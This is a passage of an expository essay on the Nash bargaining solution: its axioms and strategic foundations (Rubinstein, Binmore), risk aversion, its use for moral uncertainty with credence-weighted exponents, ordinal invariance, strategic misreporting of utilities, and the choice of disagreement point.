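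Midpoint domination can also replace most of Nash's axioms. De Clippel reports a 1983 theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin that Nash's rule is the only rule that gives a single answer to every problem and satisfies both midpoint domination and independence of irrelevant alternatives. For two parties, this follows from the triangle T in the uniqueness proof. The midpoint between the triangle's two far corners is on the frontier, so no other point in T is at least as good for both parties. A rule that satisfies midpoint domination must therefore select it, and independence then requires the rule to select the same point from the smaller set inside the triangle.

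This argument is more appealing than the original to anyone who doubts scale invariance, because it assumes only a fair minimum and independence. But it won't persuade someone who rejects independence, because other rules, including the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, also provide the minimum.

### Between the largest sum and the largest minimum

How strong is the pull towards equality? Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, draw on Moulin's work to place the Nash product in a family of rules that differ in a single number, α, for aversion to inequality. For equally weighted parties with gains g₁, g₂ and so on, the rule for a given α maximises

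g₁^(1−α)/(1−α) + g₂^(1−α)/(1−α) + …

with logarithms taking the place of these terms when α is 1. The formula gives a small extra gain a value of 1/g^α per unit when it goes to a party that has already gained g. If α is 0, every unit has the same value and the rule maximises the plain sum. If α is 1, the value is 1/g and the rule is Nash's. As α grows, whoever has gained least matters more and more, and in the limit the rule compares options only by their smallest gain. This is the maximin rule.

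| Option | First party's gain | Second party's gain | Sum | Product | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Q | 7 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

Here the sum rule selects P, Nash's rule selects Q and maximin selects R. Multiplying the second party's gains by 10 changes the sums to 20, 37 and 44, so the sum rule switches to R. The smallest gains become 10, 7 and 4, so maximin switches to P. Nash's rule still selects Q. It is the only member of the family that ignores the change of units, so it is more than an intermediate position between efficiency and equality. Giving more weight to either one requires a common unit for the parties' gains.

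If utilities are comparable, Nash's rule is closer to maximizing the sum of gains than its reputation for fairness suggests. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, shows that for two parties the Nash solution always lies on the frontier between the option with the largest sum and the option with equal gains. He proves that whenever Nash's rule selects equal gains, they also have the largest possible sum. Near an even split, the product of the gains depends almost entirely on their total, so if a larger total were available, a small step towards it would raise the product and Nash's rule would not select equal gains.

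Rachmilevitch then considers problems in which each party's best possible gain is 1, and a mixed rule that maximises the average of the sum of the gains and the smaller gain. The Nash solution lies between the mixed rule's choice and the sum rule's choice because it guarantees each party at least a half, so neither party can gain more than twice as much as the other.

### Equal in what?

The gains at the Nash solution are always equal on some scale. When we rescaled them to put the solution at (1, 1), each party gained 1, and no feasible option had a larger total. The game theorist John Harsanyi observed in 1959 that only the Nash solution both equalises the gains and maximises their sum on the same scale.

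We found these units by dividing each party's gain by whatever the rule gave it, so the result does not by itself reconcile egalitarianism with utilitarianism. We could draw conclusions about fairness from these units only if there were an independent reason to think that one unit meant the same amount of welfare for both parties. In general there isn't one, and the division of money can be quite unequal.

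*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a case in which two people divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. The first person's utility is their share, x. The second person's is √(1 − x), which makes them risk-averse. The second person finds a quarter of the pie for certain as good as a coin toss for the whole pie, because both have an expected utility of 0.5. The rule maximises the product of the two utilities, x√(1 − x). Setting the slope to zero gives 2(1 − x) = x, so x is 2/3 and the risk-averse person gets a third.

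At an even split, moving a hundredth of the pie to the first person raises their utility by 2 per cent and lowers the second person's by only about 1 per cent, so the rule gives the first person more than half. Their share rises to two thirds, where moving another hundredth would change both utilities by about 1.5 per cent. The guaranteed minimum doesn't prevent this, because it entitles the second person to half of their best possible utility, and a quarter of the pie provides that.

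More generally, if the second person's utility is (1 − x)^k, with k between 0 and 1, their share is k/(1 + k). With k at 1/4, they get a fifth of the pie. The exponent k has the same effect on the split as giving a smaller weight to a person who didn't mind risk.

Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, describe the claim that risk aversion reduces a party's share as one of the most quoted results in the bargaining literature. They also point out that the claim is odd, since the rule gives both people definite shares and nobody gambles. In standard utility theory, the same curve represents both a person's dislike of gambles and how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Volij and Winter redo the analysis using Menahem Yaari's theory, which separates these two attitudes. They find that if both parties are risk-averse, making one of them more so does not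 change the division.

The result also has exceptions in the standard theory. When a deal is a gamble that could leave a party worse off than no agreement, a more cautious party may need better terms before it will accept, so its caution can increase what it gets.

An unequal division of money between moral theories may be unobjectionable. Suppose a donor has equal credence in two theories. On the first, the good she does is proportional to what she spends on X, and on the second, it is proportional to the square root of what she spends on Y, because the first grants do the most good. If these are the theories' utilities, the rule gives X two thirds of the money and Y one third. This achieves 67 per cent of the best possible result on the first theory and 58 per cent on the second, compared with 50 and 71 per cent under an even division. Money matters on these theories only for the good it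 does, so the smaller budget for Y wrongs no one.

The same arithmetic is harder to justify when the parties are people. Suppose a rich person and a poor person will receive £100 if they can agree how to divide it. The rich person's utility rises in proportion to their share, because £100 is so small compared with their wealth. The poor person's utility is the logarithm of everything they own, a common assumption about how an extra pound matters less to people as they get richer.

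| Poor person's own money | Poor person's share of the £100 |
|---|---|
| £100 | about £45 |
| £10 | about £34 |
| £1 | about £23 |

When a poor person and a rich person divide £100, the rule gives the poor person less the poorer they are. For someone with £1, the first £23 provides 69 per cent of the utility they could gain from the whole sum, and each further pound adds less. This is believable as a prediction, since desperate people often do accept bad terms, but it is perverse as a standard of fairness. Showing that a pound does a thousand times as much for the poor person's welfare as for the rich person's would not change the division, because scale invariance makes the rule ignore any such multiplier. A utilitarian who could compare their welfare would normally give the poor person the entire £100.

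The rule also preserves inequality at the disagreement point. If both people valued money in proportion to its amount, they would get £50 each, and the gap in their wealth would stay the same. If the rich person could secure £40 without any agreement and the poor person nothing, the rule would divide only the remaining £60 equally, so the rich person would end up with £70 and the poor person with £30.

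### Rubinstein's alternating offers

The axioms describe an outcome without explaining how anyone would reach it. Nash thought a theory of bargaining should also model the negotiation as a game with definite moves and check whether rational players would arrive at the same outcome. In his 1953 game, the two parties name their demands simultaneously and get them only if both demands are feasible together. Almost any division could result, so Nash added slight uncertainty about what is feasible. As the uncertainty shrinks, the agreement approaches the Nash bargaining solution.

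The economist Ariel Rubinstein published a more natural game in 1982. One party proposes a division of a pie. The other accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer one period later. The offers can alternate forever, but each period of delay multiplies the value of any share by δ, a number between 0 and 1. Rubinstein looked for plans that each party would still want to carry out after any sequence of offers. This condition, called subgame perfection, excludes empty threats, such as a party's threat to refuse anything below 90 per cent when refusing 80 per cent would leave it worse off.

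Let s be the proposer's share. A party that refuses an offer becomes the proposer one period later and gets s, which is worth δs today. The proposer must therefore offer δs and can keep the rest, so

s = 1 − δs, which gives s = 1/(1 + δ).

The other party accepts at once. With δ at 0.5 the proposer gets two thirds of the pie, with δ at 0.9 about 52.6 per cent, and with δ at 0.99 about 50.25 per cent. The value of δ depends on how long a period lasts, so if the parties can reply almost immediately, δ is close to 1 and the advantage of going first almost disappears.

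This calculation assumes that the proposer's share is the same in every round. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) presents a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that doesn't need the assumption. In a simplified form, let M be the most and m the least that a proposer could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. A party that refuses an offer proposes next, so refusing is worth between δm and δM in today's terms. The current proposer can therefore be sure of at least 1 − δM and can't get more than 1 − δm. It follows that M − m ≤ δ(M − m). Since δ is less than 1, M and m must be equal, so only one share is possible for the proposer.

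Several rules would split a pie equally, so an equal split alone isn't strong evidence for Nash's rule. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) provides a closer connection. It also studies parties who don't mind waiting, but for whom each refusal carries a small probability p that the talks collapse and leave both at the disagreement point.

Suppose the first party's proposal would give the two sides gains of (a₁, a₂), and the second party's proposal would give them (b₁, b₂). Each party offers the other exactly what the other could expect from refusing, so

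b₁ = (1 − p)a₁ and a₂ = (1 − p)b₂.

Multiplying the second equation by a₁ and the first by b₂ shows that a₁a₂ and b₁b₂ both equal (1 − p)a₁b₂, so the two proposals have the same Nash product. They are on opposite sides of the point where the product is largest, and both approach that point as p shrinks. In the example of the risk-averse person, a 10 per cent risk of collapse gives the first person about 70 per cent of the pie if they propose and 63 per cent if the other does. With a 1 per cent risk, the figures are 67.0 and 66.3 per cent, on either side of Nash's two thirds.

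This model also gives risk aversion a role it seemed to lack in Nash's. Refusing an offer is now a gamble, and a person who dislikes gambles will accept less to avoid it. But this effect depends on what pushes the parties to agree. Binmore and colleagues show that when the only pressure is delay, the game still leads to Nash's solution, but the utilities have to represent the parties' attitudes to waiting. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* describes such cases where a risk-averse bargainer does better than a less cautious one.

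These games give separate support for Nash's rule to someone who doubts independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the rule follows from self-interest and a bargaining procedure without that axiom. Rasmusen gets an even split from another model, in which bargainers choose how tough to be. The intuition is that whoever has the larger share has more to lose if talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough.

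Strategic bargaining models support Nash's solution most strongly for two parties who know each other's preferences. With three parties, the models no longer predict a single division. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues describe an example by Shaked in which three players take turns to propose and all must agree. If the discount factor δ is at least one half, every possible division of the pie is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium. Nash's axioms still select a single answer for three parties, so the case for his solution with more than two parties has to rest mostly on the axioms.

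None of this shows that the outcome is fair, and according to the same survey, such models have only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement would be. Each party's share depends on how well it can withstand delay or the risk that negotiations collapse. If two parties discount the future at different rates and offers follow each other quickly, their shares are inversely proportional to those rates. A party that discounts the future at twice the other's rate gets one third of the total. A worker who can't pay next month's rent is in that position when negotiating with an employer who can wait.

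Unequal patience does at least produce a weighted Nash solution, with exponents that represent the parties' relative patience. On this interpretation, exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 for the first donor's theories would mean that T2 discounts the future one and a half times as fast as T1. But lower credence in a theory is no reason to treat it as less patient.

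## Choosing the parties, their weights and the measure of their gains

Nash's theorem starts from a list of parties and a utility scale for each. In practice, somebody has to draw up the list, decide how much each party should count and find the utilities. The axioms don't determine who belongs on the list and, once we drop symmetry, they allow any set of weights.

### Who counts as a party

For moral uncertainty, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a party of every theory in which the agent has any credence. Theories the agent finds very unlikely have little influence, because each theory's gain is raised to the power of the agent's credence in it. A theory with credence 0.001 and gain g contributes a factor of g^0.001 to the Nash product. If g falls from 1 to a millionth, this factor falls only to about 0.986, so small gains to theories with much higher credence can outweigh the loss.

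The weights are exponents in the Nash product, so an option that gives a theory zero gain makes the whole product zero, however small that theory's weight. A tiny weight therefore limits what an outlandish theory gains, but doesn't stop it from blocking such options.

A theory that is indifferent between the options causes a different problem, because it can make the Nash product zero for all of them. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when a charity asks him to give the money to save a child's life. George mostly believes a commonsense morality that permits either choice, but he has some sympathy for Peter Singer's view that he ought to give. If commonsense morality ranks both choices equal to a failure to agree, it gains nothing from either, so the Nash product is zero whatever George does. Nash excluded such cases by requiring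 that some option benefit every party.

Removing commonsense morality from the list gives the model an answer again, but it leaves Singer's view as the only party. George then has to give up the car even if he has very little credence in that view. He could add his own interests to the list, but they aren't a moral theory, so he has no credence to use as their exponent.

When the parties are people, we have to choose whether to count individuals or groups. Suppose a project would benefit 59 of the 60 villagers in a faction and ruin the other. If the faction is a party and its utility is the average of its members' utilities, the project may count as a gain. If each villager is a party, the ruined villager ends up below the disagreement point and the rule excludes the project. Counting individuals protects each of them, but it also lets any one of them block a project for the whole village.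 Averaging also requires a common unit for the members' utilities, which Nash's rule was supposed to do without.

Animals and future people can't refuse an offer. If the rule is meant to predict negotiations, they don't belong on the list of parties, and they get only what the bargainers choose to give them. If the rule is meant to guide an arbitrator, someone could represent them, but that person would have to judge how an animal ranks lotteries.

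Animals can also be taken into account under moral uncertainty, by including a theory on which they matter among the parties. The two approaches can give very different results. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient but knows that about 10^19 of them are alive at any time. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, this number can outweigh her doubts and lead her to devote nearly all her time and money to insects.

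Suppose instead that Heiyau uses the weighted Nash rule to divide her money between insects and people. She has a credence of 0.01 in the theory on which insects matter, and the disagreement point is the worst result for each theory. Insects then get 1 per cent of the money, however many there are. But if every insect and every person were a party with an equal exponent, and each wanted the money for its own kind, the world's roughly 8 billion people would together get less than a billionth of it. If each insect's exponent were multiplied by 0.01, to reflect a 1 per cent chance of sentience, people would still get less than a millionth.

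Future people raise a further difficulty, because a decision can affect who will exist. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor, Jane, who could fund a fertility initiative that would lead to two more births. If those children were parties, we would need their utilities at the disagreement point, where they might never exist. A person who never exists may have no utility, so the children's gains may be undefined. Jane's case avoids this problem because the parties are total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, and both outcomes have a value under each theory.

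### Why exponents should add up

Moral theories don't come in natural units, but with credences as exponents it doesn't matter whether a donor counts one theory or several versions that agree about her options. Two versions with credences of a and b and the same gain, g, contribute as much to the product as one theory with a credence of a + b:

g^a × g^b = g^(a+b)

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence.

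The unweighted rule lacks this property. In the first donor's choice between projects X and Y, the credences are 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2. With n copies of T1, the unweighted rule maximises pⁿ(1 − p), where p is the probability of X, so it selects p = n/(n + 1).

| How the donor lists T1 | Probability of X, unweighted | Probability of X, weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|
| One theory | 0.5 | 0.6 |
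| Two copies with credences of 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Three copies with credences of 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.6 |

Clone independence also gives a reason to use credences as the exponents, which Nash's axioms don't. Suppose a theory's weight depends only on its credence, and splitting a theory must never change the result. Then the weight for a credence of 0.6 must be twice the weight for 0.3 and three times the weight for 0.2. Weights that follow this pattern for every split are proportional to credences.

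Real versions of a theory usually disagree about something. Suppose the two halves of T1 favour different charities, X1 and X2, but neither half assigns any value to Y. If every gain is proportional to the money spent, and failing to agree has zero value on every theory, the weighted rule still gives X1 and X2 a combined 60 per cent of the money, and the disagreement between the halves affects only the split between those two charities.

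Merging parties is harder than splitting them, because members who disagree need a joint utility scale. Merging can also leave the members worse off. Suppose three people can divide a dollar if they all agree, and each values money in proportion to its amount. The unweighted rule maximises the product of their three shares, so each person gets a third. If two of them bargain as one party, the product has only two factors, so the pair gets half the dollar, or a quarter each, and the outsider gets the other half.

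Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox, which goes back to John Harsanyi. It is surprising because people usually form unions and alliances to strengthen their position. *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox* (Chae and Heidhues 2001) extends Nash's solution to bargaining between coalitions, treating each coalition as a single player whose preferences are aggregated from its members'. In this solution, too, forming a coalition is not advantageous in pure bargaining, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees. Each of the three people could block the deal alone, but two who join together have only one veto between them.

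Chae and Heidhues also show that forming a coalition can benefit its members when the bargaining isn't pure. For example, two workers competing for one job may do better if they agree to negotiate together, because the employer needs only one of them and can otherwise play them off against each other.

An arbitrator can remove the paradox by using group sizes as exponents. The pair then has an exponent of 2 and the outsider 1, so the pair gets two thirds of the dollar and its members are no worse off for joining. This rule applies clone independence to people. It is sensible for an arbitrator who wants everyone to count equally, but it may poorly predict the outcome of a negotiation in which two people have given up their separate vetoes.

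### Credence as a share of resources

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credences to set each theory's bargaining power, but some philosophers would use them to divide resources among the theories instead. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) imagines dividing a person into sub-agents, each fully committed to one moral theory, and giving each a share of the person's money and time in proportion to the credence in its theory. The sub-agents can spend their shares separately or trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues develop a marketplace rule from the same idea.

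In the simplest cases the two views agree. A donor with credences of 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2, and no project that both theories value, divides her money 60/40 on either view. The views differ when she can also fund the joint project Z. With credences as exponents, T2 gets the whole benefit of adding Z, and the utilities are 0.60 on T1 and 0.49 on T2. If each theory instead owns a share of the money, they start from utilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and both must gain from any trade. Dividing the gains from trade by the unweighted rule gives about 0.64 on T1 and 0.44 on T2.

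One objection to the ownership view is that it starts by dividing money in proportion to credences, and so assumes what it ought to derive. People who like to divide their donations this way want to know whether it is justified. If credences are used as exponents instead, proportional division can be derived, but only under certain conditions.

A defender of ownership can reply that using exponents is an assumption too. It is much more natural to think that a theory with 80 per cent of your credence should control 80 per cent of your resources than that it should have 80 per cent of the bargaining power. The argument about splitting theories doesn't decide between these views, because it supports proportional shares and proportional exponents equally well.

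It does count against combining proportional shares with an unweighted division of the gains from trade. If the donor splits T1 into two copies that each own 30 per cent of the money, T1 has two factors in the product and the result moves to about 0.65 on T1 and 0.43 on T2. The result again depends on how she counts her theories, and preventing this requires exponents on the gains from trade.

Treating credences as ownership shares also requires something that can be divided. In a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss, you could push a man into the path of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing two strangers. You have 10 per cent credence in a theory on which you should push him and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. As they admit, you can't divide the push between the theories. If credences are instead used as exponents, with only these two options and the worst result for each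 theory as the disagreement point, the solution is a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues think you shouldn't push, and few people would find pushing him more acceptable because a lottery had selected it.

Both views tie a theory's influence to its credence, and Plant worries that this could make theories oppose moral inquiry. He imagines a philanthropist with credences of 0.4 in theory A and 0.6 in theory B, who suspects that further study would bring her to 0.5 in each. Theory B would then lose influence, so it would want her to stop studying. But if she expects study to leave her at 0.5, her credence in each theory should already be 0.5.

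Suppose instead that study will point to the true theory with a probability of 0.8. Her credence in A will then rise to about 0.73 or fall to about 0.14, and on average it will stay at 0.4. A sub-agent certain of A expects study to raise the credence in A to about 0.61 on average, and one certain of B expects it to raise the credence in B to about 0.74 on average. Both sub-agents should therefore welcome more study, so the conflict is less serious than it looks.

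### Why scale invariance helps and what it costs

After choosing the parties and their weights, we need to measure each party's utility. Scale invariance makes this much easier because we never have to compare one party's units with another's. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of absolutist deontology, which sorts acts into permitted and forbidden ones, and scalar utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes only as better or worse. It is hard to see how we could convert one theory's units into the other's.

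Scale invariance also prevents a theory from determining a decision just because it assigns larger utilities. Suppose you are about to give to a malaria charity when you learn of a religious charity that claims to save souls from damnation. You have almost no credence in the religion, but if it is true, saving a soul is worth vastly more than saving a life. Maximising expected choiceworthiness can then require you to give all your money to the religious charity, a result that philosophers call fanaticism. Under Nash's rule, multiplying every utility on the religious theory by a billion doesn't change the choice. Fanaticism is still possible, however, because some disagreement points let a theory with low credence win outright.

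However, the rule also ignores claims about larger stakes that seem correct. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone with 60 per cent credence that eating meat is fine and 40 per cent credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. The person only slightly prefers the taste of meat, so refraining seems the obvious choice. It gives up very little even if eating meat is fine, and it might avoid a terrible wrong.

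Now suppose dinner is the only decision and the disagreement point gives each view its worst result. The rule then gives a slight preference the same range from 0 to 1 as a horror of cannibalism, so the problem has the same form as the donor's choice between X and Y. The solution is a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of meat.

Suppose one dose of a painkiller is available to a person with a broken leg and a person with a mild headache, and neither gets it unless they agree. The unweighted rule recommends a fair coin toss. We have good evidence that a broken leg hurts more, both from how people behave and from having similar bodies ourselves, but the rule doesn't use it. We have no comparable evidence about the stakes of different moral theories, so scale invariance is easier to accept for theories than for people.

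Giving the party with more at stake a larger exponent would move the lotteries in the right direction. But the exponents would no longer represent credences or numbers of people, and whoever set them would have to compare the parties' stakes, which scale invariance was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Stakes within a theory

The rule can still take account of stakes in a more limited sense. Even without a common unit, we can compare how much importance a single theory attaches to different decisions, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call intratheoretic stakes. These stakes affect the result when there is more than one issue to settle, because each theory can give way on issues that matter little to it.

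Suppose the person choosing dinner must also choose between two charities, each favoured by one of the views. On the permissive view, eating meat is worth 1 and funding its favoured charity is worth 10. On the strict view, avoiding meat is worth 10 and funding its favoured charity is worth 1. The disagreement point is zero for both.

| Dinner | Charity | Gain on permissive view | Gain on strict view |
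|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | Permissive view's favourite | 11 | 0 |
| Salad | Permissive view's favourite | 10 | 10 |
| Meat | Strict view's favourite | 1 | 1 |
| Salad | Strict view's favourite | 0 | 11 |

The weighted rule now selects salad and the permissive view's charity without a lottery, and would do so for any credence in the permissive view between about 9 and 91 per cent. Within that range, a lottery that included another option would reduce one view's gain by a larger weighted percentage than it increased the other's.

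Plant reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. He compares the two views to friends who regularly meet for dinner. One will only eat at vegan restaurants, and the other doesn't much mind where they eat. They will probably eat vegan food, and the second friend may ask to choose the bar next time.

Doubling every gain on the strict view would not change this result. But if avoiding meat were worth 1 on that view and its charity 10, the money would matter most on both views, and the trade would no longer be possible. The result depends on how a theory's concerns compare with one another, so a theory on which every decision matters enormously has no advantage over one on which every decision matters slightly. Intratheoretic stakes also don't help a person who has only dinner to decide, since there is nothing to offer in return.

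### Theories that only rank

Some theories have no utility scale. As Plant notes, a deontological theory might hold that murder is worse than theft without implying how much worse. Any numbers in the right order can represent its ranking, so a rule for such theories should give the same result if we replace utilities of 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 2 and 100. This requirement, ordinal invariance, is much stronger than scale invariance, which requires the same result only when we change a scale's zero and unit.

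Ordinal invariance is far too strong a requirement for two parties. Kıbrıs reports a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley about two-party problems with infinitely many alternatives, such as dividing a sum of money. The only rules that satisfy ordinal invariance in these problems either give one party everything it could get or always stay at the disagreement point.

The tariff negotiation from the discussion of the axioms shows why. At a tariff of t, the EU's utility was 1 − t and the candidate country's was t. We could relabel these utilities as 1 − t² for the EU and t² for the country. Both parties would still rank the tariffs in the same order, and the frontier would look the same because the two utilities would still add up to 1 at every tariff.

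Suppose a rule selected a tariff of 1/2 in the first version, with utilities of (1/2, 1/2). Since the second version has the same feasible set and disagreement point, the rule must select utilities of (1/2, 1/2) there too. Those utilities now correspond to a tariff of about 0.71, but ordinal invariance requires the tariff to stay at 1/2, which is a contradiction. The same argument excludes every other tariff except 0 and 1, the only numbers that equal their own squares.

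The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* illustrates this with two people who both prefer more cake to less. Their rankings are identical, so only a difference in what happens without an agreement could justify giving them different amounts. To divide the cake in any other way, we need to know more about them than their rankings.

The problem is easier with three parties than with two. Safra and Samet (2004) report in *An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players* that Shapley found an efficient and symmetric rule for three parties that depends only on how they rank the outcomes. They extend the rule to larger groups.

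The construction for three parties proceeds in rounds. When they divide a dollar, the first round gives the amount that any two could each have if the third had nothing, which is 1/2. The second gives the amount that any two could each have if the third had 1/2, which is 1/4. Later rounds give 3/8, then 5/16, and the amounts converge to 1/3. Relabelling the utilities doesn't affect the process, because each round depends only on which combinations are feasible.

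With two parties, the same process never settles. In the first round, each party could get the whole dollar if the other got nothing. In the second, each would get nothing if the other got the whole dollar, and these two rounds repeat forever. Even with three parties, the process wouldn't immediately help a donor with unequal credences, because Shapley's rule treats the parties symmetrically.

Kıbrıs notes that many rules satisfy ordinal invariance if there are finitely many options and lotteries aren't available. Voting is an obvious candidate, and some philosophers have proposed voting methods for moral theories that only rank options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think voting is a poor choice for theories that have utility scales, because it discards the extra information.

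Absolute prohibitions raise another difficulty. Suppose a theory ranks saving two lives above saving one but forbids any act that carries a risk, however small, of killing an innocent person. A lottery between saving two and killing someone is then worse than saving one for certain if there is any chance of killing, and better if there is none, so no such lottery is exactly as good as saving one. The theory therefore violates one of the conditions for having a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

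We could assign killing a large negative number instead. With utilities of 2 for saving two people, 1 for saving one and −1,000 for killing, the theory would permit a risk of up to about one in a thousand of killing someone in order to save the second person. An absolutist would say this is no longer the same theory. Removing forbidden options in advance respects the prohibition, but then any theory with positive credence rules out whatever it forbids, and two theories with opposed prohibitions could leave no options. Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only theories with suitable scales.

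Other theories measure outcomes but leave open how to treat risk. Such a theory might hold that saving ten people is twice as good as saving five, but not settle whether a coin toss to save ten is as good as saving five for certain. If the two are equally good, utility rises in proportion to the number of lives saved; if the coin toss is worse, utility rises more slowly than that. Someone has to choose, and the choice affects the result. In the previous section's example, two thirds of the donor's money went to one cause because the other had a square-root utility.

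### Asking the parties for their utilities

People do have attitudes to risk, but they may not be able to put a number on each option. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, study a mediator who knows only the direction in which each party would most like to move from the current proposal. The parties they have in mind are people, or language models acting for them, who know what they want but can't or won't state a utility. The mediator could estimate these directions by proposing small changes and asking each party whether it prefers the new proposal.

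Gupta and colleagues prove that no algorithm with only this information can find Nash's solution for every problem, even if the set of proposals and the parties' preferences are mathematically well behaved. In one of their examples, two parties choose a point x between 0 and 1. The first wants to move towards 0 and gains 1 − x², while the second wants to move towards 1 and gains 1 − (1 − x)². By symmetry, Nash's solution is x = 0.5.

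If the first party's gain is 1 − x⁴ instead, it still wants to move towards 0 from every point, so the mediator hears the same answers. But the Nash solution is now at about x = 0.60, so an algorithm that gives the same reply to both problems must be wrong about at least one.

We could distinguish these two cases by asking the first party whether it would prefer x = 0.5 for certain or a gamble with an 85 per cent chance of x = 0 and a 15 per cent chance of no agreement. With the first set of utilities, the certain option is worth 0.75 and the gamble 0.85, so the party takes the gamble. With the second set, the gamble is still worth 0.85 but the certain option is worth about 0.94, so the party refuses the gamble. To apply Nash's rule to people, one has to ask them such questions or infer the answers from their behaviour.

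As a substitute, Gupta and colleagues propose an algorithm called DiBS, in which a mediator starts with any proposal and repeatedly adjusts it a little. Each party pulls the proposal towards its favourite with a force equal to the distance between the two. In the example, the first party pulls towards 0 with a force of x and the second towards 1 with a force of 1 − x, so the proposal settles at 0.5 with either set of utilities. If both parties pulled with equal force regardless of distance, their pulls would always cancel out and the proposal would stay where it started.

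Gupta and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, DiBS converges to proposals that satisfy a standard test for Pareto optimality, and that relabelling the parties' utilities doesn't affect DiBS. This is consistent with Shapley's result, which concerns rules that depend only on utilities, because DiBS also uses distances between proposals. But those distances depend on how we describe the proposals. If the parties bargained over x² instead of x, the halfway point would be x² = 0.5, where x is about 0.71. DiBS therefore needs a scale for the options instead of a utility scale. Money or land may have an obvious scale, but a choice between policies often doesn't.

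Parties who state their own utilities may have a reason to lie. Kıbrıs works through a version of the tariff negotiation in which each side declares a utility function and Nash's rule then sets the tariff. Both sides know that the country wants a high tariff and the EU a low one, but each can pretend to be more or less averse to risk than it is.

| Country declares | Tariff if EU declares 1 − t | Tariff if EU declares √(1 − t) |
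|---|---|---|
| t | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| √t | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Whatever the other side declares, the country gets a higher tariff by declaring t than by declaring √t, and the EU gets a lower tariff by declaring 1 − t than by declaring √(1 − t). Both sides therefore declare risk-neutral preferences, even if they are risk-averse, and the tariff is 1/2. The EU gains nothing by declaring 2(1 − t), because the solution is scale invariant. But the solution does depend on the curvature of the declared utility functions, and the rule does nothing to prevent the parties from misreporting it.

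Kıbrıs credits the general result to Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979). Under Nash's rule, each party does best to declare the least risk-averse utility function that fits its known preferences, whatever the other party declares. If both do this when dividing a single good, they get equal shares. Lying then removes one of the rule's less attractive features, that it gives cautious people less. If only one party is honest, though, it gets less than it would by lying. The risk-averse person who got only a third of the pie in the previous section could have had half by declaring a linear utility function.

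With several goods, parties can also lie about which goods they prefer. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies two people who declare utility functions and divide the goods by a rule such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's. One stable outcome is roughly what they would reach if they had equal budgets and bought what they really wanted at market prices. When lying leads to this outcome under either rule, the choice between them matters less than their axioms suggest.

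Moral theories don't report their own utilities, so any misreporting comes from the person who writes them down. A donor who wants more of the money to go to project X can give T1 a linear utility function and T2 a curved one, perhaps without noticing.

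## Choosing the disagreement point

In Nash's rule, the disagreement point excludes every option that would leave a party worse off than no deal, and it sets the zero from which we measure each party's gains. Because the rule compares percentage changes in gains, lowering a party's disagreement utility makes each further unit of utility count for less and weakens that party's bargaining position.

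The first donor's case, with credences of 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2, illustrates both effects. If disagreement has zero utility on both theories, the weighted rule selects a lottery between project X and the joint project Z, whose expected utility is about 0.60 on T1 and 0.49 on T2.

If failing to agree instead means drawing one of the theories at random, with her credences as the probabilities, and funding its favourite project, the disagreement point is (0.6, 0.4). Choosing Z for certain is no longer allowed, because it gives T1 only 0.55. Among the remaining lotteries between X and Z, T1 could gain at most 0.073 and T2 at most 0.089. Because the frontier is straight here, T1 gets 60 per cent of its maximum gain and T2 gets 40 per cent of its own. The solution moves to about (0.64, 0.44), a lottery with a 21 per cent chance of X and a 79 per cent chance of Z. The theories now share the benefit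 of adding Z, which previously all went to T2.

That change is modest, but a disagreement point that is much worse for one party than for the other can reverse a decision. Suppose one moral theory counts suffering anywhere in the world and another counts only what happens in the local community. Measured from the way things are going now, option A gives them gains of (2, 10) and option B gives them (4, 6). The products are 20 and 24, so B wins. (If lotteries are available, a 75 per cent chance of B does slightly better, at 24.5.)

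Suppose we measure instead from the worst possible outcome, a global catastrophe that is 10,000 units worse than the present course on the first theory but only 2 units worse on the second. The gains become (10,002, 12) for A and (10,004, 8) for B. The products are about 120,000 and 80,000, so A wins, and no lottery does better. The utilities of A and B have not changed, but B's gain on the first theory, which was twice A's, is now only 0.02 per cent larger. The first theory, on which the catastrophe is much worse, has therefore lost nearly all its influence on the choice.

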